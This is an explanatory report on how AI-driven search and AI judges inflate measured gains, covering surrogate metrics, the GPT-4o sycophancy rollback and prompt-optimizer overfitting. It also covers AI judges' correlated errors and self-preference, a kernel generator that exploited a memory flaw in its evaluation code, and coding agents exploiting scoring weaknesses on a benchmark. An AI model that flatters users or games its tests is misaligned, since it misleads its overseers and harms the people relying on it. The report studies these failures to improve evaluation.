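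A proxy metric's past accuracy is a guide only for changes like those already tested. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a firm that finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60 well. If a team then sends users a notification every seven days, day-7 engagement will rise, but it will no longer predict day-60 engagement as it did before. The same may happen with AI-generated changes that raise the proxy in ways staff had not tried before.

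### How well two weeks predict two months

A surrogate index predicts a long-run outcome from short-run measurements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested a simple version on 200 A/B tests of Netflix's personalization algorithms, with 1,098 treatment groups in all. The index used a metric's daily values over the first 14 days to predict its average over the first 63 days. The researchers then compared the launch decisions Netflix would have made using the index with those it would have made using the actual 63-day average, if it launched every version with a significant gain.

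Launch decisions based on the index matched those based on 63-day results about 95% of the time, largely because most versions did not qualify on either measure. Of the versions that qualified on the index, 79% also had a significant gain after 63 days. Of the versions with a significant gain after 63 days, 65% qualified on the index. Together, these figures imply that only about one version in ten qualified at 63 days, so launching nothing would have matched the 63-day decisions about 90% of the time. However, no version that qualified on the index turned out significantly worse.

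Zhang and colleagues argue that the shorter tests are worth the missed launches. Netflix would need to run about 53% more tests to make up for the misses, and cutting tests from two months to two weeks makes room for up to 300% more. This assumes that the extra tests cost little and that the additional ideas are as good as the old ones.

The comparison also somewhat favors the index, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average and come from the same users, so the two share some noise. Even 63 days would have been too short to detect Facebook's reversal. Since the index and the outcome use the same metric, the study tests whether two weeks are long enough, but not whether the metric is what Netflix wants.

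By 2026 most of the workshop participants agreed that the early value of a long-run metric is hard to improve on as a predictor of the long-term effect. Complex indices fitted to ordinary user data may do worse. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, such methods often gave biased estimates of that effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. The participants thought firms still had to run at least a few long experiments as a check.

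### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A product can pass its tests and still fail because of metric error, as a 2025 update to ChatGPT did. On April 24 and 25, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

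OpenAI trains such models by having them write answers, rating the answers with several reward signals, and making highly rated answers more likely. This update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also found that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers.

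OpenAI's evaluations before launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage. The training and the launch test therefore partly relied on the same measure, users' immediate approval. If users approve of flattery that does them no good, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a test that measures approval. A larger A/B test would probably have given the same result.

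Expert testers had also tried the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy either, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Faced with good metrics and a few subjective warnings, the company launched the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

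The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Finally, it promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release.

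These measures add information whose errors differ from those in user ratings. However, vague unease among testers will sometimes hold back a good update, and OpenAI's account omits how often such warnings had proved wrong before. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That would reduce the error in the metric itself, but long-term satisfaction takes months to observe, so OpenAI would need either slower launches or a proxy.

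## Search that learns from its own scores

So far, we have assumed that a firm draws N candidates independently, scores them all and picks once. An AI system can instead read the scores, revise the best candidate, score the revisions on the same data and repeat for many rounds. Prompt optimizers and coding agents often work this way.

To see how a lucky error carries over in a single round, suppose a bank wants an AI model to sort customer messages and has 16 labelled messages for scoring the model's instructions.

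1. The current instruction, the leader, sorts 8 of the 16 messages correctly. With unlimited messages its accuracy would also be 50%.
2. The model reads the leader and some of its mistakes, and writes four new versions.
3. The bank scores the four rewrites on the same 16 messages. Suppose none is really better than the leader. If their errors are independent, the best one gets about 10 right on average.
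4. This rewrite becomes the leader, with a recorded accuracy of 62.5%.
5. In the next round, the model revises the new leader, and the bank compares the results with the recorded 10.

The leader's score now includes two lucky answers, and later rounds do not remove them. A rewrite with a real accuracy of 56% needs at least 11 right answers to replace it, and has only a 23% chance of getting them. Four more rewrites, each with a real accuracy of 50%, have a 36% chance that at least one reaches 11. Because only a higher score replaces the leader, the recorded score never falls and can rise even when accuracy does not.

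If all rewrites were equally good and their errors independent, twenty rounds of four would be equivalent to picking the best of 80 at once, and the final leader would score about 13 out of 16. In a real search, however, a rewrite resembles the leader it came from, so their errors may be correlated. The model may also tailor its proposals to the items it has seen.

Replacing an old leader with a new one gives a measured gain whose error is

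[S(new) − S(old)] − [M(new) − M(old)] = [S(new) − M(new)] − [S(old) − M(old)].

Each time a new leader replaces an old one, the measured gain is therefore too high by the new leader's overstatement minus the old leader's. When the gains are added up over a whole run, the overstatements of the leaders in between cancel, so the total gain is too high by the final leader's overstatement minus the starting version's.

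### Models that rewrite their own instructions

For *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Litao Hu and Yutong Tang ran such searches with Qwen language models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The same model did the tasks and rewrote the instructions. The tasks were sorting questions by the kind of answer they require, sorting bank customers' messages, and grade-school mathematics. Each search started from a one-sentence instruction, ran for 20 rounds of four rewrites, and used the same selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items for scoring throughout. Under the "greedy" rule, the best rewrite replaced the leading instruction whenever it scored higher. Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on 600 held-out items. They fixed their hypotheses before the first run and ran each condition eight times.

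With 16 selection items, the final leader's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, depending on the model and task. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The table shows how many points of the gap arose during the search, averaged over models and tasks.

| Selection items | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
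| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Most rewrites after the first did harm. In separate runs, Hu and Tang checked every rewrite on held-out items and found that the later ones lowered accuracy by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points.

Larger selection sets improved the search itself on only some tasks. In sorting questions, the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 items to 24.2 with 256, and the larger model's rose from 14.0 to 20.4. Set size made no reliable difference in mathematics. On the bank messages, searches with 16 items raised the score by 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy stayed about the same.

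Firms usually start with more than a one-sentence instruction, so the researchers also had a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, refine an instruction that was already competent. With 16 items, scores rose by 14.8 points on the questions and 11.7 on the bank messages, but held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points on the questions and rose by only 0.2 on the bank messages. With 256 items, scores rose by 6.0 and 3.6 points, and most of that gain carried over to held-out accuracy, which rose by 4.6 and 2.0 points.

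### Two prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang found the same overstatement in two widely available tools. GEPA revises instructions using written feedback on their failures, and returns the version with the best score on a selection set that it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 writes a fixed pool of instructions at the start and then searches among them. The table compares the gains on the selection set with the real gains, in points. The GEPA figures are from after 1,000 scored answers.

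| Optimizer and task | Selection items | Gain in score | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, questions | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| GEPA, questions | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, bank messages | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, bank messages | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| MIPROv2, questions | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, questions | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, bank messages | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, bank messages | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

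The tools use these scores internally. GEPA's developers measured their published gains on separate test sets, so the table does not cast doubt on those gains.

With GEPA, the small selection set made the reported gain far too high but did not make the product worse. Scoring a version on 16 items takes a sixteenth as many answers as scoring it on 256, so GEPA can search much more with the same number of answers. After 2,250 scored answers, it had collected 91 versions with 16 items and only 9 with 256. On the questions, the real gain was 18.5 points with 16 items and 19.0 with 256. On the bank messages, the real gains were 3.7 and 0.8 points, a difference within the range of chance.

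MIPROv2 had nearly the same pool of instructions in both conditions, so the small set saved money but did not lead to more search. The larger set doubled MIPROv2's real gain on the questions but cost sixteen times as much to score. A firm with a fixed testing budget therefore can't assume that more precise scores will give it a better product. It can be much more confident that the score from a search on a small set is too high.

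### Why stricter rules did not help

An obvious remedy is to demand more evidence before replacing the leader. Hu and Tang tried three such rules. The first required a statistically significant gain at the 5% level. The second chose the best rewrite on half of the items and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. The third used previous runs to calculate a bar like the one described earlier for harmful candidates.

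None of the alternatives beat the greedy rule over whole runs. With 16 items, the calculated bar ended an average of 2.1 points below greedy (standard error 1.1), and the split test ended 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2). The significance test rejected so many real improvements that it lowered scores by 7.4 and 12.3 points on the question task. The study could reliably detect an average benefit from the calculated bar only if it was about 3 points or more, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

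The result is surprising because the calculated bar did help when the researchers tested decisions one at a time, drawing new items for each. With 16 items, the greedy rule lowered accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while the calculated bar raised it by 0.28. The greedy rule replaced the leader in 44% of these decisions, while the calculated bar did so in only 8%.

Reusing the items may explain the difference. A leader with a lucky score is hard to beat, so its luck works as a hidden threshold, as in the bank example. This makes the greedy rule stricter than it looks, so an explicit threshold adds less. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. In the first round with 16 items, the measured gains of adopted rewrites were 9.1 points too high, almost exactly the 9.0 the statistical model predicted for new items. For rewrites that replaced an already selected leader, the measured gains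 were 5.2 points too high, compared with the 9.7 the model would predict.

In a small experiment with 64 items, the researchers drew a new selection set every round. The search replaced its leader twice as often as when it reused the same set, and the final real gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This is weak evidence that reuse helps, because the experiment covered one task with three runs per condition, and the runs with new items also had fewer usable rewrites. The hidden threshold may also make the search miss real improvements. Of the late rewrites, 14% scored slightly better than the leader on the held-out items, but the differences were too small to tell whether those rewrites were really better.

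### Checking the final version on fresh items

A firm can keep its search unchanged and correct only the gain it reports. After 19 rounds, Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the leading instruction on 64 items that the search had never used. This took 128 scored answers, a tenth of what a search with 16 items uses to score its rewrites. Across 151 such searches, the gain measured on the selection set was too high by 10.8 points on average, with a typical error of 15.5 points. Measuring the gain on the fresh items removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points.

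The held-out test removes the bias, but 64 items is still a small sample. Suppose exactly one of the two instructions is right on about 17% of items. The difference on a single item then has a standard deviation of about √0.17, or 0.41, so the average over 64 items has a standard error of 0.41/8, or about 5 points. The rest of the 5.7 points comes from the held-out items used to estimate the true scores, which were also limited in number.

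The average real gain in these searches was 6.2 points, so the error of one check was nearly as large as the gain itself. A firm that checks 100 searches, each on different fresh items, will know their average gain to within about half a point but won't know which searches worked. Detecting a gain of a few points in a single search takes a few hundred items.

Shrinking each measured gain using the search's own estimate of reliability also removed most of the average bias, and it needs no fresh items. But the averages for particular tasks were still off by up to 8.5 points, because this method cannot detect luck that the rewrites share with the leader.

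### Reusing test data in theory and on Kaggle

A firm can reliably compare many candidates on the same test data if it fixes the candidates in advance. If it scores k candidates on n items, the chance that any measured accuracy is off by more than ε is at most 2k · exp(−2ε²n). With 10,000 candidates and 10,000 items, all errors stay below about 2.5 points with 95% probability. This guarantee no longer holds once earlier scores influence later candidates.

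Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how large the error can then get. They simulated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 attributes and a yes-or-no label, all random. Their analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard error in each, and let them vote on the label. No method can be right more than 50% of the time on new records, but with 500 attributes, accuracy on the held-out records was still above 63%.

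Picking the single best of the 10,000 attributes would have given an accuracy of only about 52%, by the formula for independent candidates. The vote inflates accuracy more because it adds up many small chance advantages. Each kept attribute pushes the held-out vote towards the correct label by 0.015 on average. Together, 500 attributes push it by 7.6, compared with a random spread of √500, or about 22, which is enough to get 63% right. A search that combines the best-scoring parts of earlier candidates can go wrong in the same way.

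Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout that limits how much each answer reveals about the held-out data. An algorithm compares a model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out records. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. In the simulation, this prevented the false 63%. The guarantee covers only a limited number of these noisy answers, after which the analyst needs new data.

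*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) offers a simpler rule for contests in which teams submit models repeatedly. A team sees a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, the old score stays. In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples. Under the Ladder, it grows at most as the cube root of log(k)/n, which is far slower in k. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the two methods gave nearly the same ranking because little overfitting had occurred.

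That contest was typical. Kaggle scores each submission on a public part of the test data and keeps a private part for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, some with tens of thousands of submissions. Even among the top submissions, any overfitting usually inflated public accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets (90 examples in one case) or did not split the data randomly. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

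More recent work also finds less harm than the worst case. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), about 60% of the automated searches for good model settings showed no harm from tuning too closely to the validation data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes that image-recognition models ranked in nearly the same order on new data after years of reusing the same test data. A stable ranking helps a firm choose, but the scores can still be too inflated to report.

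The size of the test set explains much of the contrast with the instruction searches. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 12.5 points with 16 items and 0.5 points with 10,000. Kaggle also limits how often teams can submit, and teams have their own training data for developing models. Blum and Hardt add that people who use the test data only to check whether a new model scores well above their previous best are in effect following the Ladder. The hidden threshold in Hu and Tang's searches is similar, but it depends on luck instead of a chosen margin.

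Which of these cases applies to a firm depends on how large the real differences between candidates are compared with the noise, not just on the number of users. An A/B test with a million users resembles the 16-item sets if those differences are smaller than the noise, and Kaggle if they are much larger.

### Searching against a learned reward

When the score is a model's prediction, searching harder for a high score can lower the true value of the option chosen. Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then optimize the language model against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on preference labels from the large model, optimized answers against the smaller models, and measured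 how the large model scored the results.

The effort measure K in this work is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the optimized answers have moved from the original ones. Picking the best of N answers gives K = ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for N = 1,000. The true reward rose at first in proportion to √K, much as the best of N independent candidates improves as N grows, and then fell. If the smaller models' errors had been independent and normal, the true reward would have kept rising, so those errors must have been especially large, or especially harmful, among the answers the models rated highest.

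Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later found the same pattern in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). Correcting for a known bias towards long answers did not eliminate it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that, under their assumptions, the attainable gain from search grows roughly like √K or √(log M), whichever is smaller. Here M counts the comparisons between answers that the reward model learned from. Once K exceeds about log M, more search brings no further gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

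They varied M from 600 to 300,000 in their experiments, picked the best of up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest true reward for each M. These rewards closely followed the predicted curve. More data helps only a little, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √(log M) by only 40%. The experiments again used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, so the result still needs to be tested with human preferences.

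### When the search finds a flaw in the evaluator

A search can also raise its score by exploiting a mistake in the scoring code. In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models to write and evolve kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's chips. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), Sakana claimed some kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library.

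Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that outside users soon failed to reproduce the gains, and that one measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, an OpenAI employee, pointed to an error in the code and noted that Sakana's two benchmark runs had given very different results. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which the company admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, the exploit let the system avoid the check that a kernel's output was correct.

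Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an updated benchmark for AI-written kernels, describes how such an exploit can work. A kernel that does nothing appears extremely fast, and it can pass if the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds an earlier correct answer. In other cases, the model wrote a kernel but never called it, using an existing library function instead.

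Such a flaw causes metric error, which a repeat test with the same code would not reveal. Search makes the problem worse than independent sampling does. Suppose one new candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw. Among 1,000 independent candidates, about one will do so, and an engineer who finds it can choose the runner-up instead. In a search, the first candidate to exploit the flaw becomes the leader, and later rounds revise it. If this happens halfway through, most of the remaining candidates may contain the exploit, which would waste the second half of the budget.

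Like the CUDA Engineer, the coding agents Codex from OpenAI and Claude Code from Anthropic explicitly exploited weaknesses in how their programs were scored, in their case on *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to detect such behavior. The Stanford lab responded to the flaws it found by tightening its tests and adding guidelines for judging whether a claimed speedup is plausible. A plausibility check can catch flaws that nobody has identified, but only if the false gain is implausibly large. An exploit that made a kernel look 10% faster would probably pass.

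## AI judges and simulated customers that share the generator's errors

An AI model can quickly write 1,000 versions of a page, but a firm may have enough users to test only about twenty. The firm can use a second model to select which versions to test.

The simplest evaluator of this kind is a language-model judge. The firm gives the model a candidate and a list of criteria and asks for a rating, say from 0 to 10. Or it shows the model two candidates and asks which is better, then asks again with the order reversed, because order can affect the answer. The score is the average rating or the share of comparisons won. A response predictor is a statistical model fitted to past results, such as clicks, that predicts the result for a new candidate. A simulated customer is a language model that answers as one particular person. The firm describes the customer's age, interests and habits, shows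 the page, and asks whether this person would buy. The score is the share of simulated customers who say yes, compared with the share for the current version.

Repeating the questions removes random variation in the answers, but not metric error. If the generator and the judge learned from similar data, both may overrate the same things. For example, if both overrate countdown timers, the generator will write many pages with timers and the judge will rate them highly.

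### Why ten judges may be little better than one

A firm might average the scores of several models. Suppose each judge's error has variance v, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The average error of J judges then has the variance

(1/J²) · [J · v + J(J − 1) · r · v] = v · [r + (1 − r)/J].

If the judges' errors are independent, averaging ten judges' scores leaves 10% of a single judge's error variance. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is r = 0.6, ten judges leave 64%, and even a thousand would leave 60%. Averaging J judges reduces the variance as much as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1) · r) independent ones, so ten judges with r = 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent judges.

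Suppose the true values of 100 candidates and the errors of a single judge both have a standard deviation of one. The judge's top choice is worth 1.77 on average. Averaging the scores of ten judges would raise this to 2.39 if their errors were independent, but only to 1.96 if the errors had a correlation of r = 0.6.

Arbuzov points out that a larger panel also looks more trustworthy than it is. Random variation between repeated scores averages out, so twelve judges with nearly identical biases give much steadier scores than one judge but are almost as biased.

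### Errors common to all candidates

Some shared errors do not affect which candidate wins. Write judge j's score for candidate i as

S(i, j) = T(i) + c + d(i) + u(i, j),

where T is the intended value, c is an error common to all candidates, d is an error that all judges make about candidate i, and u is judge j's own error. Averaging over judges reduces only u. The correlation r in the formula above is the share of d in the variance of d + u.

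The common error c cannot change which candidate wins, but it distorts the comparison with the current version if that version does not share it. Suppose judges overrate the polished style of AI writing by one point, and people wrote the current page. Every AI candidate then scores one point too high relative to that page, and the firm may replace it with a worse one. The candidate-specific error d affects which candidate wins, and the winner's d is too high on average for the same reason that its noise is.

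*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured both parts for simulated survey respondents. Six language models answered 60 questions as people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with real surveys. All six models shared 58% of the error variance. About two thirds of this shared part was the same in every country, so it cancels when a researcher compares two countries, much as c cancels between two candidates. The rest of the shared part, about a fifth of all error variance, does not cancel.

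Disagreement between the models can't reveal an error they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues generally that judges' scores alone cannot identify an error that all the judges make about a particular answer. To find such an error, a firm needs outside evidence, such as human ratings or sales, or further assumptions about how the errors arise.

### How often models make the same mistakes

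*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%, though this baseline is somewhat too low if one wrong option is more tempting than the others. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

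The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This made less accurate models look better than they were, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Models more accurate than the judge looked worse than they were.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and Kohli compared their votes with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. On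 two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. People disagreed about many of these items, but differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

The r in the formula is the correlation between the judges' errors, not between their scores. Good judges' scores should correlate to some extent because they rate the same answers. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), the scores of 12 models had an average correlation of 0.61, and a firm that used this figure as r could be too pessimistic about its panel.

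An obvious remedy is a judge from a different company than the generator, but this may help only a little. In Kim and colleagues' first dataset, two models from the same company agreed in their errors only about two percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why the judge's accuracy can matter more. If two models wrongly accept shares p and q of all false claims, and these errors have a correlation of r, both accept the same false claim with probability

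p · q + r · √(p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the share of false claims that both accept is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%, while halving one model's error rate instead reduces it to 6.3%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models by reading verdicts from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different method of reading the activations, the share rose slightly.

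### Whether judges favor their own kind

Self-preference means that a judge rates its own output above equally good output from others. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) gave early evidence of this bias in news summaries and linked it to the models' ability to recognize their own text.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges also favor other models whose answers resemble their own. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, without seeing the solutions. The share marked right correlated with the model's similarity to the judge, at 0.84 on average. Better models tend to be more similar to a good judge, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 with accuracy held constant.

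In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, but only 67% of a larger Llama model's. A firm that relied on this judge would have picked the small Qwen model, even though it got only 41% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions, while the Llama model got 51%.

Later work suggests that researchers had overestimated pure self-preference. A judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because it cannot tell which answer is right. To allow for this, in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's own inferior answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model and asked again. Across 37,448 comparisons, only about 10% of the measured self-preference remained. In their rerun of the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 preferred its own inferior summaries less often than those of other models.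 Some models still clearly favored themselves on general-knowledge questions.

For screening, the size of a judge's error matters more than its cause. A judge that cannot recognize the generator's mistakes will let them through, whether or not it would also miss another model's mistakes. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges are especially likely to prefer their own answer over a better one on tasks where they performed poorly as generators.

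*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias in 20 models released in 2024 and 2025. It used pairs of answers that two other AI models had rated equally good, and compared how often a judge chose its own answer with how often it chose a given answer from another source. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored those from other sources, and three showed no clear bias. The difference ranged from +31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a firm needs to test its own judge to know even the direction of the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that also process images and found self-preference in all of them, as well as signs that models built on Qwen favor one another.

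If one model writes all the candidates, self-preference is mostly an error they all share, so it mainly affects the comparison with the current version. When a firm pools candidates from several vendors' models to get more variety, self-preference favors some candidates over others. Suppose 50 candidates come from the judge's own model and 50 equally good ones from another, with the same spreads as in the example of 100 candidates. If the judge adds one point to the score of each candidate from its own model, a candidate from that model will win about 86% of the time.

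### Simulated A/B tests at Amazon

In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) tried to reproduce 67 past comparisons from marketing A/B tests at a large online retailer. For each comparison, they created 1,000 simulated customers from the behavioral profiles of real customers who had taken part. They gave a general-purpose language model each profile with the marketing message and had it predict whether the customer would click. They tested both the old and the new message on every simulated customer, in random order, and used the difference in predicted click rates as the score.

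The simulated customers responded far too strongly to changes. On average, the predicted effect differed from the measured one by several times the size of a typical real effect. When the researchers sorted the tests into launch, harmful and inconclusive, the simulation matched the real test 41% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

The simulation predicted the correct direction in 70% of the tests. Predicting a gain every time would have been right in 57%, and the simulation did lean towards gains. The real results were also so noisy that two runs of the same test would have agreed in direction only 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence of any skill.

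They then corrected the predicted effect sizes using data from before each test. They simulated customers who all saw the old message, compared the predictions with what the real customers had done, and fitted a curve that estimates actual behavior from predicted behavior. Applying this curve to 16 of the tests cut the squared error about 77-fold, after allowing for noise in the real results.

Such a correction makes a forecast more realistic but does little to help a firm choose. Dividing every simulated effect by ten, for example, leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. And when real effects are tiny, forecasts close to zero have a small squared error even if their order is random. Hut and Masoero compare each new message only with its control and do not report whether the simulation ranked several new messages correctly, so their study gives no good evidence that such a simulation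 can pick the best candidates.

Adding simulated customers reduces the noise in the simulation, but they all run on the same language model, so even 1,000 of them can make the same errors in predicting what people click on.

### Research ideas before and after execution

Some flaws in a candidate appear only once someone builds it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured this effect for research ideas about prompting language models. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each, 24 from an AI system and 19 from human experts. The researchers spent an average of about 100 hours carrying out their ideas, and each wrote a short paper. Experts had rated the proposals without knowing where the ideas came from, and experts from a similar pool rated the finished projects. The table shows the average ratings on a ten-point scale.

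| Rating | Proposal | Finished project | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |

The AI ideas lost their lead. Their final ratings were lower than those of the human ideas, which could be due to chance, but their larger drop from proposal to finished project is statistically clear. Reviewers may be stricter with finished work, but that would lower the ratings of human ideas too. The additional 1.35 points that the AI ideas lost overall is therefore a better measure than their total drop of how much reviewers had overrated them as proposals. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see the results.

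Selection may have contributed to this. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system had generated 4,000 initial ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The experts' ratings played no part in that ranking, so they were not inflated in the way a winning score usually is. But a ranker that reads only proposals favors whatever looks good in a proposal, and human readers may like the same features. If so, the scoring errors that helped ideas win the tournament would also have raised the experts' ratings. Si and colleagues did not test this explanation.

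### When a weak judge helps

Screening can help even if the judge is poor, as long as the firm makes the final choice with an A/B test. In the earlier example with fixed traffic, true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, and testing 22 randomly chosen candidates gives a winner with an average true effect of 0.70. If a judge instead picks the 22 highest-scoring candidates from a pool of 1,000, their scores lie on average 2.38 standard deviations above the mean. If the judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with the true effects, the shortlisted candidates have an average true effect of ρ · 0.5 · 2.38. The A/B test then adds the gain from choosing among the 22.

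| Correlation ρ | Average of shortlist | Winner after A/B test | Judge's top choice, without A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.24 | 0.44 | −0.32 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.81 |

A judge with a correlation of only 0.3 raises the winner's value by almost half. If the firm skips the A/B test and uses the same judge's top choice, that choice is worth less than the winner among 22 random candidates. The judge's errors do not inflate the A/B score, which is true of any screening done on separate data.

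The correlation has to hold among the candidates that the generator produces. A judge may easily tell a good page from a terrible one but be useless for ranking 1,000 competent pages. Shared errors make this more likely. If the generator has already discarded the drafts it rates poorly, a judge that rates drafts the same way will give the remaining ones similar scores. In Si and colleagues' study, even human experts' ratings of proposals were mostly weakly correlated with the ratings of the finished projects. And if the generator keeps revising its candidates to raise the judge's score, as in the searches described earlier, the correlation may fall over time.

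### Checking the judge against live results

A firm can estimate ρ by comparing the judge's scores with A/B results, but it should include some randomly chosen candidates because the shortlisted ones all have similar, high scores. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 across the whole pool shrinks to about 0.1 among the top 22, so a firm that checked only those might discard a useful judge.

Noise in the A/B tests also lowers the measured correlation. At this example's reliability of 53%, a true correlation of 0.3 appears as 0.3 · √0.53, or about 0.22. Distinguishing that from zero takes roughly 80 randomly chosen candidates. If a firm reserves two of its 22 test slots for random candidates, it loses little in each round, but the check takes 40 rounds. Running the judge on past A/B tests is faster, though a judge that works on changes made by human staff may do worse on AI-made ones.

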